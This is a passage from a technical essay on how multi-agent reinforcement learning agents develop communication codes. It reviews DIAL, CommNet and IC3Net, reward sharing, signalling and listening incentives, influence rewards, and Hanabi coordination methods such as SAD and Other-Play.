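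This also helps the pair with 70% odds start communicating. When the speaker sends message 1 with probability 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, the listener's best guess is always A, so the reward doesn't depend on the message. But a listener that predicts rewards accurately expects guess A to succeed 70.8% of the time after message 1 and 69.2% after message 0. That small difference is enough for DIAL to make the speaker's messages differ more between the two states.

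The escape depends on the listener learning to predict rewards. A listener that had learned only to guess A, whatever the message, would pass no gradient back. The gradient is also zero if the listener's predictions don't depend on the message, although random starting weights make this unlikely. Foerster and colleagues did not test the 70% game, but they make a similar argument about a game where every message earns zero on average until the agents have a code. In that game, the speaker's errors cancel out under RIAL, but the gradients that DIAL passes back from the listener do not.

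### A light switch and handwritten digits

The first test was a version of a well-known riddle. Each day, a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, which is the only way to leave a message. The prisoner can see the switch, set it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement, -1 for a wrong one, and 0 if time runs out.

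With three prisoners and six days, all four versions (RIAL and DIAL, each with and without shared weights) learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL with shared weights learned by far the fastest. The prisoners it trained used the switch to record whether one or two of them had been in the room, so the third could make the announcement.

With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. DIAL with shared weights again performed best. DIAL without shared weights did about as well as RIAL with shared weights, which Foerster and colleagues take as a sign that the gradient gives agents richer information. RIAL without shared weights, the only one of the four versions in which the agents were separate learners, did no better than agents with no switch at all. With three prisoners, it had found a code from a shared reward alone.

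Sharing weights helps because every prisoner both sets and reads the switch. With a single network, whatever one prisoner learns applies to all of them, so two prisoners are much less likely to develop opposite codes. OpenAI Five's heroes had the same advantage, although they mostly didn't need a code.

Foerster and colleagues also tested two games with images of handwritten digits. In the first, two agents each see a coloured digit and can send one bit. Reporting whether the digit is odd or even earns the receiving agent an average of 2 points, while reporting its colour earns it 1. DIAL did far better than RIAL, which switched between poor codes.

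In the other game, the agents send one bit at each of several steps and guess each other's digit at the end, for 0.5 points per correct guess. Four of the bits arrive in time to be useful, just enough to encode ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn, even with shared weights. DIAL needed shared weights to reach the best code in both games, so neither sharing weights nor passing gradients was enough alone.

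A later method removes DIAL's mismatch between training and use. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a scheme in which the speaker adds a random number to its signal, rounds the result and sends it. The listener subtracts the same random number, which leaves the original signal plus independent noise, so gradients pass through correctly even though the message is discrete. The two agents need synchronised random number generators.

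In one of their tests, a speaker told a listener which of six locations was the goal. One location was the goal 51.5% of the time, so a listener could have done fairly well by always going there, but the pair reached a 100% success rate. They used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest. This fits the idea that gradients can help when one state is much more likely than the others, though training also used a shared critic.

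### Averaged messages and individual rewards

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) connected agents more completely in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. In their system, CommNet, each agent receives the average of its teammates' hidden states, the internal numbers their networks compute. All CommNet agents share weights and receive the same reward. OpenAI Five's cross-hero pool is similar, except that it takes the largest value rather than the average.

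In a simple test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 had to each pull a different lever, and each was given only its own identity. Trained by reinforcement learning, they pulled 94% of the levers when they exchanged messages through CommNet and 59% without messages.

IC3Net, by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, changed two things. The first was a gate that lets an agent stay silent. Agent j receives

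cⱼ = C · (1/(J − 1)) · Σ gₖhₖ

where the sum runs over its teammates, hₖ is teammate k's hidden state, J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. The gate gₖ is 1 if teammate k chooses to speak and 0 if it doesn't. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the gate learns by REINFORCE. Agents therefore learn what to say from gradients and when to speak from trial and error.

The gate is useful when agents have conflicting interests. In one experiment, predators searched a grid for a stationary prey. The prey could also send messages, and it earned reward until a predator reached it. The prey learned to stay silent. Predators that competed for reward mostly communicated before they reached the prey and stopped afterwards.

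The second change was to give each agent its own reward. In terms of team spirit, CommNet trains at 1 and IC3Net at 0. The main results were:

| Task | No messages, own reward | No messages, averaged reward | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prey, 10 × 10 grid (steps) | 28.1 | 28.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| Finding prey, 20 × 20 grid (steps) | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 52.4 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 29.8% | 30.2% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
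| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 3.4% | 3.4% | 54.3% | 89.3% |
| Traffic Junction, hard (success) | 35.0% | 47.0% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| StarCraft exploration, smaller map (wins) | 35.4% | 18.0% | 9.2% | 64.2% |

Most of IC3Net's advantage seems to come from its individual rewards. Singh and colleagues kept the gate open throughout Traffic Junction, so the gate can't explain the difference there. On the large predator grid, agents with individual rewards and an open gate took 50.2 steps, slightly fewer than with a learned gate. In StarCraft exploration, CommNet did worse than agents that exchanged no messages. Its agents tended to gather in one place before they started searching, and the averaged reward didn't show which of them had covered new ground.

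IC3Net's agents learn to send useful messages even though they earn nothing from a teammate's success, because the listener's gradient passes through the message into the speaker's network. If a car crashes because it ignored or misread a message, training changes the weights that produced the message as well as those that read it, so the speaker doesn't need an incentive to help. A separate learner would not receive this gradient, and would be in the same position as the chef who stopped supplying ingredients. IC3Net's success with individual rewards is therefore a poor guide to how separate learners should share rewards.

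The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) reran the predator task with settings meant to match the original. On the large grid, IC3Net needed 75.3 steps and CommNet used all 80, so the ranking held but the gap was much smaller. Even agents without messages did much worse than before on the smaller grid (40.0 steps against 28.0), which suggests that the two versions of the task differed. Kaman also found that the gate opened and closed erratically during training.

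### More cars as training proceeds

In Traffic Junction, cars follow fixed routes through one or more crossings, and each car can only move forward or brake. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, and at every step a car loses 0.01 points for each step it has already spent on the road. Singh and colleagues let each car see only its own location, so the cars could avoid each other only through messages. An episode counts as a success if no cars collide.

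The curriculum increases how often cars arrive. At each entry point, the probability of a new car at each step stays low for the first 250 epochs (an epoch here is ten weight updates), rises steadily until epoch 1,250, and then stays constant for another 750 epochs. In the medium version, it rises from 0.05 to 0.2. With four entry points, about one new car arrives every five steps at first and four every five steps later, up to the limit on cars. In the hard version, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The lower final rate explains why agents without messages did better on the hard version than on the medium one.

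Starting with few cars probably makes the messages easier to learn as well as the driving. When only two cars are on the road, each receives the other's message undiluted, but with ten, each message makes up only a ninth of the average a car receives. Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed that trained CommNet agents often sent vectors close to zero, perhaps because messages can't be understood when every agent sends one at once.

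This curriculum resembles the way OpenAI phased in new actions. Singh and colleagues say it makes training easier, but its effect is unknown because they used it for all four methods in the table and report no run without it.

### Adding agents one at a time

Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a different curriculum with agents that learned separately, each with its own Q-learning network and its own experience. The agents were simulated robots that fetched pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they easily blocked each other. Two robots learned together first. Each new robot then learned from scratch while the earlier ones kept their policies fixed, so its teammates' policies didn't change as it learned.

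The robots affect one another by getting in each other's way and through "virtual pheromones". Whenever a robot moves, the simulation updates a map with the robot's position, its latest action and whether it is carrying a pellet. Nearby robots can read these traces, which fade over time. The designers chose what a trace records and a robot can't change it, so there is no code to learn. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes signals, which a sender produces on purpose, from cues, which others simply observe. These traces are closer to cues.

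Aina and Ha added shared reward, pheromones and the curriculum in turn, for teams of up to five. Shared reward alone did not prevent jams. Pheromones helped teams of three and four, but five robots still got stuck until the curriculum was added to the training. A wider comparison counted successful deliveries per episode:

| Robots | Separate Q-learners | PPO with a shared critic | Pheromones, shared reward and curriculum |
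|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 99 | 87 |
| 3 | 99 | 92 | 102 |
| 4 | 73 | 57 | 115 |
| 5 | 79 | 21 | 114 |
| 8 | 35 | 2 | 110 |

Eight robots delivered slightly fewer pellets than four, so the curriculum taught the extra robots more to stay out of the way than to contribute. In the team of five, two stood idle. Idling makes sense in a crowded tunnel, and an idle robot still earns the shared reward for what the others deliver. The wider comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum, since the full system also had the pheromones.

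Fixed teammates could be more useful for learning a code, because a newcomer with a competent partner gets a strong gradient from the first game and must adopt the partner's code. But the first pair would still have to find a code without this help.

In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) expanded teams by cloning every agent, then trained all the agents further with critics that saw the whole team. As with the copied weights in Capture the Flag, the clones would inherit any communication code instead of learning it separately.

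### Testing the ingredients separately

Recent work tests gradients, curricula and shared rewards in different systems, which makes it hard to compare their effects.

*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of gradients. Its agents attack a simulated computer network, and each can ask a teammate for one item from what that teammate has observed. Blocking the task gradient from reaching the three parts of the network that choose what to request and from whom reduced the reward from 1,527 to 1,331 with independent PPO, and from 1,941 to 864 with a shared critic. Those parts still had another training signal that favoured informative requests, so the experiment may understate the value of the gradient. However, with a shared critic, blocking the gradient to only one of the three parts gave a lower reward (618) than blocking it to all three, so the exact sizes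 of these effects are doubtful. The messages were also plain observations, so the agents had to learn what to ask for but not what a symbol means.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which describes language models that exchange hidden states instead of text, has the clearest result on curricula. Without the curriculum, the receiving model had to interpret these states from scratch, training became very unstable, and the model understood the messages much less well. Another part of the training encouraged the model to respond to the messages. When the researchers removed it, the model learned to ignore the messages and relied on the written task. A curriculum can therefore matter a great deal for learning to understand messages, at least when they are this complex.

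Shared reward causes a problem even when the listener already understands the language. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), several speakers describe different views of a scene to a fixed language model, which answers a question. All the speakers get the same score, so a useless message earns as much credit as the one that contained the answer. The problem is worse for questions the listener could answer without any messages. IC3Net's individual rewards don't solve this, because only the listener answers.

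None of these studies varies all three ingredients in one task. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) concludes more generally from its own experiments that useful codes rarely develop under ordinary computing limits unless designers supply helpful environments, rewards and built-in biases.

### Acting apart without learning apart

After training, DIAL's agents can act separately, each using its own observations and the bits it receives. During training, however, updating the speaker requires gradients from inside the listener's network. This is true even when the two have different weights, so DIAL's agents do not learn separately even without shared weights. CommNet and IC3Net also pass gradients between agents, and their agents share weights.

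Newer systems have the same limit. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains senders with gradients from the receivers' policies and critics, and *Learning to Communicate* (2026) passes gradients through a chain of language-model agents. This works when one developer controls every agent during training, but not when agents come from different developers and can't access each other's networks, or when robots keep learning after deployment without a central computer.

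*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) gives up these advantages. Its agents have no shared weights or central critic, and they learn to send messages with PPO, just as they learn any other action. The speakers must therefore estimate a small gradient from noisy rewards, the problem that extra rewards for informative messages are meant to solve.

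## Separate learners rewarded for speaking and listening

A speaker that learns separately can only learn that some messages tend to come before higher rewards, so it needs a share of the reward its listeners earn. OpenAI's team spirit formula determines that share, and low team spirit is much worse for learning to send messages than for learning to play. Berner and colleagues did not make the following calculation, but it uses their formula.

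### The speaker's share

Suppose that in a team of n agents only the listener earns a reward, ρ. The team average is then ρ/n, and at team spirit τ the speaker receives τρ/n. If the speaker had earned the reward itself, it would have received 1 − τ + τ/n of it. The speaker's weight on the listener's reward, relative to its own, is therefore

w = (τ/n) / (1 − τ + τ/n) = τ / (n(1 − τ) + τ)

This relative weight matters because the speaker's own reward varies for reasons unrelated to its messages, and that variation hides what a message did. With the same assumptions about noise as in the earlier calculation, detecting a message's effect on one listener takes 1/w² + n − 1 times as many samples as detecting an equally large effect on the speaker's own reward without sharing. The table compares this with the earlier figures for an ordinary action in a team of five:

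| Team spirit | Weight on the listener's reward (w) | Samples for an ordinary action | Samples for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.079 | 1.02 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.11 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.79 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

OpenAI's starting value of 0.3 barely increases the number of samples needed to learn ordinary actions, but a speaker would need about 33 times as many samples at 0.3 as at 1. A team that has to learn a code might therefore do better with full reward sharing from the start, at least for the part of the network that chooses messages.

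The problem is smaller for rewards that already go to the whole team, such as Dota's points for towers, because an agent whose message helped earn them would receive as much as any teammate.

Even a fully shared reward doesn't eliminate babbling, as the two-state game showed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a class of games, including those with a common reward, in which separate policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Babbling is such an equilibrium, so convergence does not guarantee communication.

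### Why potential-based shaping leaves babbling in place

Potential-based shaping doesn't remove babbling either. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent guarantee to several agents. For any course of play, a shaped agent's total reward is its original total minus Φ(s₀), by the same cancellation as before. So if the other agents' policies are fixed, a change of policy that wouldn't raise the agent's total reward without shaping won't raise it with shaping. Because this holds for each agent, the Nash equilibria stay the same, however many agents receive the extra reward. *ARMS* (2026) proves a similar result for any change of reward that preserves each agent's ranking of the courses of play.

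Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state worth 9 points or to a risky one. In the risky state, the agents earn 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 otherwise. Separate Q-learners without shaping learned to coordinate for the 10 points 72% of the time. Shaping with a potential that favoured matching actions raised this to 100%.

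A potential that favoured mismatched actions reduced it to 0%. However, those agents settled on the safe state and did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. Agents did learn to mismatch when the researchers gave them a 30-point bonus for it, which was not potential-based.

A good potential might similarly lead agents away from babbling, but it would be hard to design. If a speaker learns from complete returns, as in REINFORCE, the extra rewards after it chooses a message add up to −Φ(s) whichever message it sends, so the shaping acts only as a baseline. Q-learning can benefit because it updates from estimates before the game ends. However, the potential would have to rate some combinations of state and message above others, so the designer would be choosing the code.

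Team spirit can change the equilibria, so it is not shaping in this sense. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The paper argues that researchers should report such a reward as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. A designer has to make this kind of change to remove babbling.

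### Extra training terms for each side

Eccles and colleagues made such a change by giving the speaker and the listener separate incentives to use the channel. They took the two underlying ideas, positive signalling and positive listening, from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

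A natural measure of signalling is the mutual information between a message m and the speaker's history x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The information is high if the speaker uses many different messages overall but its choice is predictable from what it has seen. Eccles and colleagues found that maximising this directly gave poor results. They suspect two causes: the gradient becomes infinite when messages are fully predictable, and there is no gradual path between some of the most predictable codes. They therefore trained the speaker to minimise

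−λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

averaged over its experience, where λ sets the weight of the first term. They usually set the target to about half the maximum entropy, which leaves some randomness in the speaker's choice.

In the two-state game, half the maximum is 0.5 bits. A speaker that meets this target with a different usual message in each state sends the usual message about 89% of the time. The listener in the 70% pair can start to gain once reliability passes 70%, so by following these messages it could earn 0.89 instead of 0.7.

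The listening term compares the listener's policy π with an estimate π̄ of how it would act on average without the messages. The listener minimises

−Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

where x′ is its history with the messages removed. In the two-state game with both messages equally common, the sum is exactly |q1 − q0|, the difference that multiplies the speaker's gradient. Listening has a cost while the speaker is still babbling. In the 70% pair, a listener that followed random messages would earn 0.5 instead of 0.7, so the term needs a weight above 0.2 to make listening worthwhile.

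Both terms use only an agent's own observations, messages and actions, so the agents remain separate learners. Neither term directly rewards a useful code. Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of satisfying the terms do not help with the task, and that the terms are meant only to get the agents to start using the channel.

In the first of two tests, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages. The listener sees the message and another digit, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener names the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener has to guess the speaker's digit, so the agents can earn only 0.1 on average. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as successful if its final reward was above 0.2.

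The second test, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps. One agent can find treasure quickly but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search four tunnels. They can send five symbols. A run was successful if it scored more than 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel. Each setting had 50 runs:

| Extra terms | Successful runs, sum of digits | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
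|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The researchers also measured how much each agent could gain from the channel given its partner's current behaviour. In the digit game, the listening term first raised the speaker's potential gain, and the signalling term first raised the listener's. This is good evidence that the terms lead each agent to give the other something to learn from, as intended.

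The terms were less successful at producing good codes. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both terms, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. Both tasks were fully cooperative, and Eccles and colleagues warn that when agents' interests conflict, an agent that signals and listens readily may be easier to exploit.

### Rewarding a speaker for its influence

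Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. For a message m from agent k, the influence reward is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first distribution gives agent j's action probabilities after the message, and the second averages those probabilities over the messages k might have sent. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The message part of the network learns from αe + βc, where e is the agent's own reward from the game, while the part that chooses ordinary actions learns only from e. The weight on influence, β, rises gradually during training, much as team spirit did in Dota.

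Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker can gain influence this way only by sending useful messages. Since listeners learn only from the game's rewards, they should ignore messages that don't help them.

Groups of five agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Cleanup is similar to Clean Up, the river-cleaning task described earlier. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby. Each agent earned rewards only for itself, which corresponds to a team spirit of 0. In the calculation above, a speaker with a team spirit of 0 has nothing to learn from.

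Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with the same channel and no influence reward, and they earned more for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the message part received no reward from the game at all. The researchers also tested influence through ordinary actions. The final scores for the whole group were:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
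| Standard learning | 89 | 485 |
| Penalties for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Agents rewarded for influencing others through messages did better than standard learners in both games, but slightly worse than agents rewarded for influencing others through actions. In one Cleanup run, an agent rewarded for the influence of its actions moved only when it was going to collect an apple, so agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movement whether there were any.

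These scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five random seeds each. In Harvest, they also excluded runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because the group scores higher when one agent takes nothing.

The agents in the message experiment were not fully separate learners either. They shared no weights, but the training code used the listeners' networks to calculate influence. In the experiment in the last row of the table, each agent instead learned its own model of how the others would respond, which made independent training possible. That experiment used ordinary actions, not messages, so Jaques and colleagues did not show that separate learners can develop a message code this way.

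They also tried sharing rewards directly. In both games, the best results came when each of the other agents' rewards counted 0.85 times as much as an agent's own. For a team of five, that is a team spirit of about 0.97, higher than the roughly 0.83 that worked best for Guo and colleagues in Clean Up. The rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points for the group left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less.

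Eccles and colleagues tried rewarding the speaker's influence in their own tasks and found no benefit. All 50 runs failed in the digit game, and Treasure Hunt showed no significant improvement. They explain that for a fixed listener, the most influential message has nothing to do with what the speaker sees. In the two-state game with q1 = 0.51, q0 = 0.49 and both messages equally common, the speaker earns about 0.0002 for either message in either state. A more responsive listener would increase this payment, but would still give the speaker no reason to send different messages in A and B. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the related point that the reward pays for influence whether or not anyone benefits. (Later work with language models rewards speakers for changing listeners' beliefs instead.)

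The speaker in Cleanup had the same weak incentive, so something else must explain its success. Its messages may already have been informative by accident, which Lowe and colleagues found can happen.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent picks an action and a table gives both agents' rewards. The table changed every round, and both agents could see all of it. They exchanged messages before acting, and appeared to use them to announce their moves. When each agent had two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages.

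The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages still had a mutual information of 0.198 with the sender's actions, although no other agent received them. The average reward was also almost the same, at 1.42 instead of 1.43.

This happened because the same hidden layers fed both the action output and the message output. As the network learned to choose actions, these layers separated situations by the action each one required, so even an untrained message output gave different messages for different actions. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

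Listeners had little reason to use these accidental signals. They could already see the sender's rewards, and a separate model predicted the sender's action about as well without the message as with it.

Jaques and colleagues' agents also used shared layers to choose both actions and messages, and their messages were mostly about their own actions. The influence reward may therefore have strengthened existing signals. The speaker in the digit game had no other action for its messages to reflect, which could explain why the same reward failed there. Repeating the Cleanup experiment with a separate network for messages would test this.

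These results also affect how researchers should check for communication. A correlation between messages and what the sender sees or does is not enough to show it. Correlating messages with the listener's actions is better, but it can miss communication when averaged over many games. For example, a speaker may truthfully announce its move while the listener's best reply depends on a random reward table. The listener uses every message, yet over many games each message precedes each reply equally often.

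Lowe and colleagues instead recommend measuring what they call the causal influence of communication. The researcher changes only the message and measures how much the listener's action probabilities change. In their own games, the message had practically no effect in 89% of cases with two actions and 99.9% with eight.

The version of causal influence that Lowe and colleagues used measures only a message's effect on the next action, so it can miss a message that matters several steps later. A high score on this measure is therefore not necessary for listening, although *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient. Eccles and colleagues measured a longer-term effect in Treasure Hunt by fixing the message to the symbol most associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the searching agent then reached that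 tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

A listener can also respond to messages without benefiting from them. The Honor of Kings agents that followed commands at random would pass a test for causal influence, but they won far fewer games than agents that ignored their teammates. Researchers therefore also need to compare rewards with and without a channel. Lowe and colleagues advise training new agents without the channel for this comparison. If researchers instead mute the channel after training, the agents may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages were never useful.

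### Communication from reward alone

Some separate learners do not need these additions. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, another version of *From Grunts to Lexicons*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave separately trained agents no reward for communicating.

Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid must pick up the more valuable of two items at the same moment. Each sees only the squares around it and the value of one item, and neither can see the other agent. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols, which arrives a step later. Both receive 1 plus a bonus for speed if they succeed, and −1 if they fail. After training, pairs succeeded in 98.7% of games.

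The researchers also trained agents without a communication channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. They compared agents with and without the channel in games where both items had high scores, so an agent couldn't tell from its own item which was better. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, and agents without them 40%. Agents without a channel reached 60% when they could see each other, so some information also passed through their movements.

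Several features of the task probably helped. The reward is fully shared, so the listener's success has a weight of 1 in the speaker's reward, and neither agent can succeed alone. Games last at most ten steps, so the result arrives soon after the messages that affected it. The bonus for random messages is a fifth of the bonus for random actions, which reduces one of the pressures towards babbling identified by Eccles and colleagues.

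The scores also vary from game to game. An agent that sees a score near the top of the range should almost always choose its own item, but one that sees a middling score has roughly even odds. A slightly informative message can change the best choice when the score is middling, but it never can for the listener in the 70% pair. But even odds are not enough by themselves. In Eccles and colleagues' first task, all the speaker's digits were equally likely, and learners without extra terms still failed in every run.

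Accidental signals may account for part of the difference. The foraging agents used the same memory network to choose actions and messages, so an agent heading for its own item may have sent different symbols from one heading elsewhere. Such signals were redundant in Lowe and colleagues' games. In the foraging task, the partner could see neither the other agent's score nor its movements, so a code could have developed from these signals. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did not test this.

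The amount of training probably mattered too. Each run lasted two billion steps, or at least 200 million games, although a run with a pair took only about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. In a second, harder game, agents could communicate only from neighbouring squares and had to pick up items in the order they had appeared. A group of three reached a 97.5% success rate, but it began to converge only after about a billion steps. This fits the two-state game with equal odds, where a pair needs only enough experience.

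The small vocabulary seems not to have mattered. Groups of three still succeeded in about 97% to 98% of games with 8, 16 or 32 symbols instead of four.

It's less clear whether the result extends to larger tasks. When the researchers moved trained agents to a 9 × 9 grid, success fell from 96% to 33%, and adding one obstacle to the original grid reduced it to 53%. These tests measured how well existing skills transferred, so they don't show whether agents could learn a code on a larger grid from the start. The researchers expect that more complex tasks may require agents to share gradients or parameters.

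The study by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues and the 28% of Treasure Hunt runs that succeeded without extra terms both show that separate learners can develop a code from reward alone. The study did not test the signalling and listening terms, so it doesn't show whether they would have made learning faster.

Unexpectedly, an agent from a trained pair succeeded in only 6.5% of games when it played with a copy of itself. It had learned to send one code and understand another, which was enough for playing with its partner. When the researchers trained three agents together, success with a copy rose to 94.4%, because each agent had to understand two others. Including games with copies in a pair's training raised the pair's success rate with copies to 96.8%, but in those games a single network was both speaker and listener.

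Larger groups took longer to train, up to three days for 15 agents. In one experiment, 15 agents arranged in a ring each trained only with their two neighbours. Adding games against copies of themselves helped the agents understand others they had never met, but success still fell as the distance around the ring increased.

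## Hanabi and referential games: larger training and unfamiliar partners

The foraging pairs that failed with copies of themselves had each developed a code that worked only between the two original partners. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Agents trained on billions of moves can score almost perfectly with familiar partners but close to zero with unfamiliar ones.

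### A game of hints

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand, for example that the third and fifth cards are 1s. Discarding a card earns a token back. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three usually scores zero.

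Hanabi has no separate message channel, so players can communicate only through hints and other moves. The rules give each hint a literal meaning, and players can add a second meaning by convention. They might agree, for instance, that a hint about blue also means "play your newest card".

The literal meaning of hints makes it easier to start communicating in Hanabi than in the two-state game. At the start of a game, almost any 1 is safe to play, so a hint that a card is a 1 is useful even if the partner gives hints at random. The listener can therefore learn from the first game onward, and once it responds to hints, the speaker can learn too.

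### What large-scale self-play achieved

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a problem that exploration causes. Learning agents sometimes act at random, and their teammates can't tell a random hint from a deliberate one. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, acts at random 10% of the time, and would deliberately give a certain hint in only 2% of situations. When a teammate sees this hint, the probability that the agent really is in one of those situations is

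(0.905 × 0.02) / (0.905 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98) ≈ 0.79

In SAD, each agent selects two actions during training. It plays the exploratory one, but its teammates also see the action it currently rates best. After training, exploration stops and the two actions are the same, so the agents no longer need the extra information.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, used PPO with a common reward for up to 10 billion steps. In one version, the critic saw only what the player saw. In the other, it also saw the player's own cards. The average scores were:

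| Players | Q-learning | SAD | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, critic sees own cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.87 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.69 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.27 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 22.06 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

With two players, the choice of method made almost no difference. With five, the better-informed critic added 2.3 points, much more than the comparisons Amato reviews would suggest. In all four methods, the players shared one set of weights, so these results don't show what separate learners could do with the same amount of training.

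SAD ran 6,400 games at a time on one machine. After 72 hours and billions of samples, scores for three to five players were still rising, so more training would probably have helped. The amount of training doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since Hu and Foerster report that an earlier agent trained on 20 billion samples with a different algorithm averaged only 16.80 with five players. The self-play agents found good codes but not the best ones, since hand-written programs came close to perfect scores with three to five players by using a code in which every teammate learns something from each hint.

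### Why two training runs disagree

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 two-player SAD agents with different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when each played with itself, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from different runs play together. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

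The two-state game shows how this happens. Let u = pA − pB be the speaker's difference and v = q1 − q0 the listener's. If the two states are equally likely and both agents follow their gradients with step size α, one update changes the differences to

u + αv and v + αu

The sum u + v therefore grows by a factor of 1 + α at every step, while u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. The sum's initial sign determines which code the pair learns. A pair that starts with u = 0.02 and v = −0.01 learns to use message 1 for A, but if v starts at −0.03, the pair learns to use it for B.

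Both pairs eventually score 1 on their own but 0 when partners are mixed across pairs. More training makes each pair better at its own code but can't make the two codes match, because the training runs are independent.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' solution, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximises the expected score J(π₁, π₂) of two policies that train together. Other-Play instead maximises

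E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random symmetry that relabels the second player's policy.

In one example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from different runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Under Other-Play, the 0.9 lever is the best choice because it is the only one that no symmetry can swap with another.

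In Hanabi, the training code shuffles the colours separately for each player. One player's blue may be the other's red, so the players can't learn to give blue hints a special meaning that red hints lack. A hint still points to the same cards, so it keeps its literal meaning.

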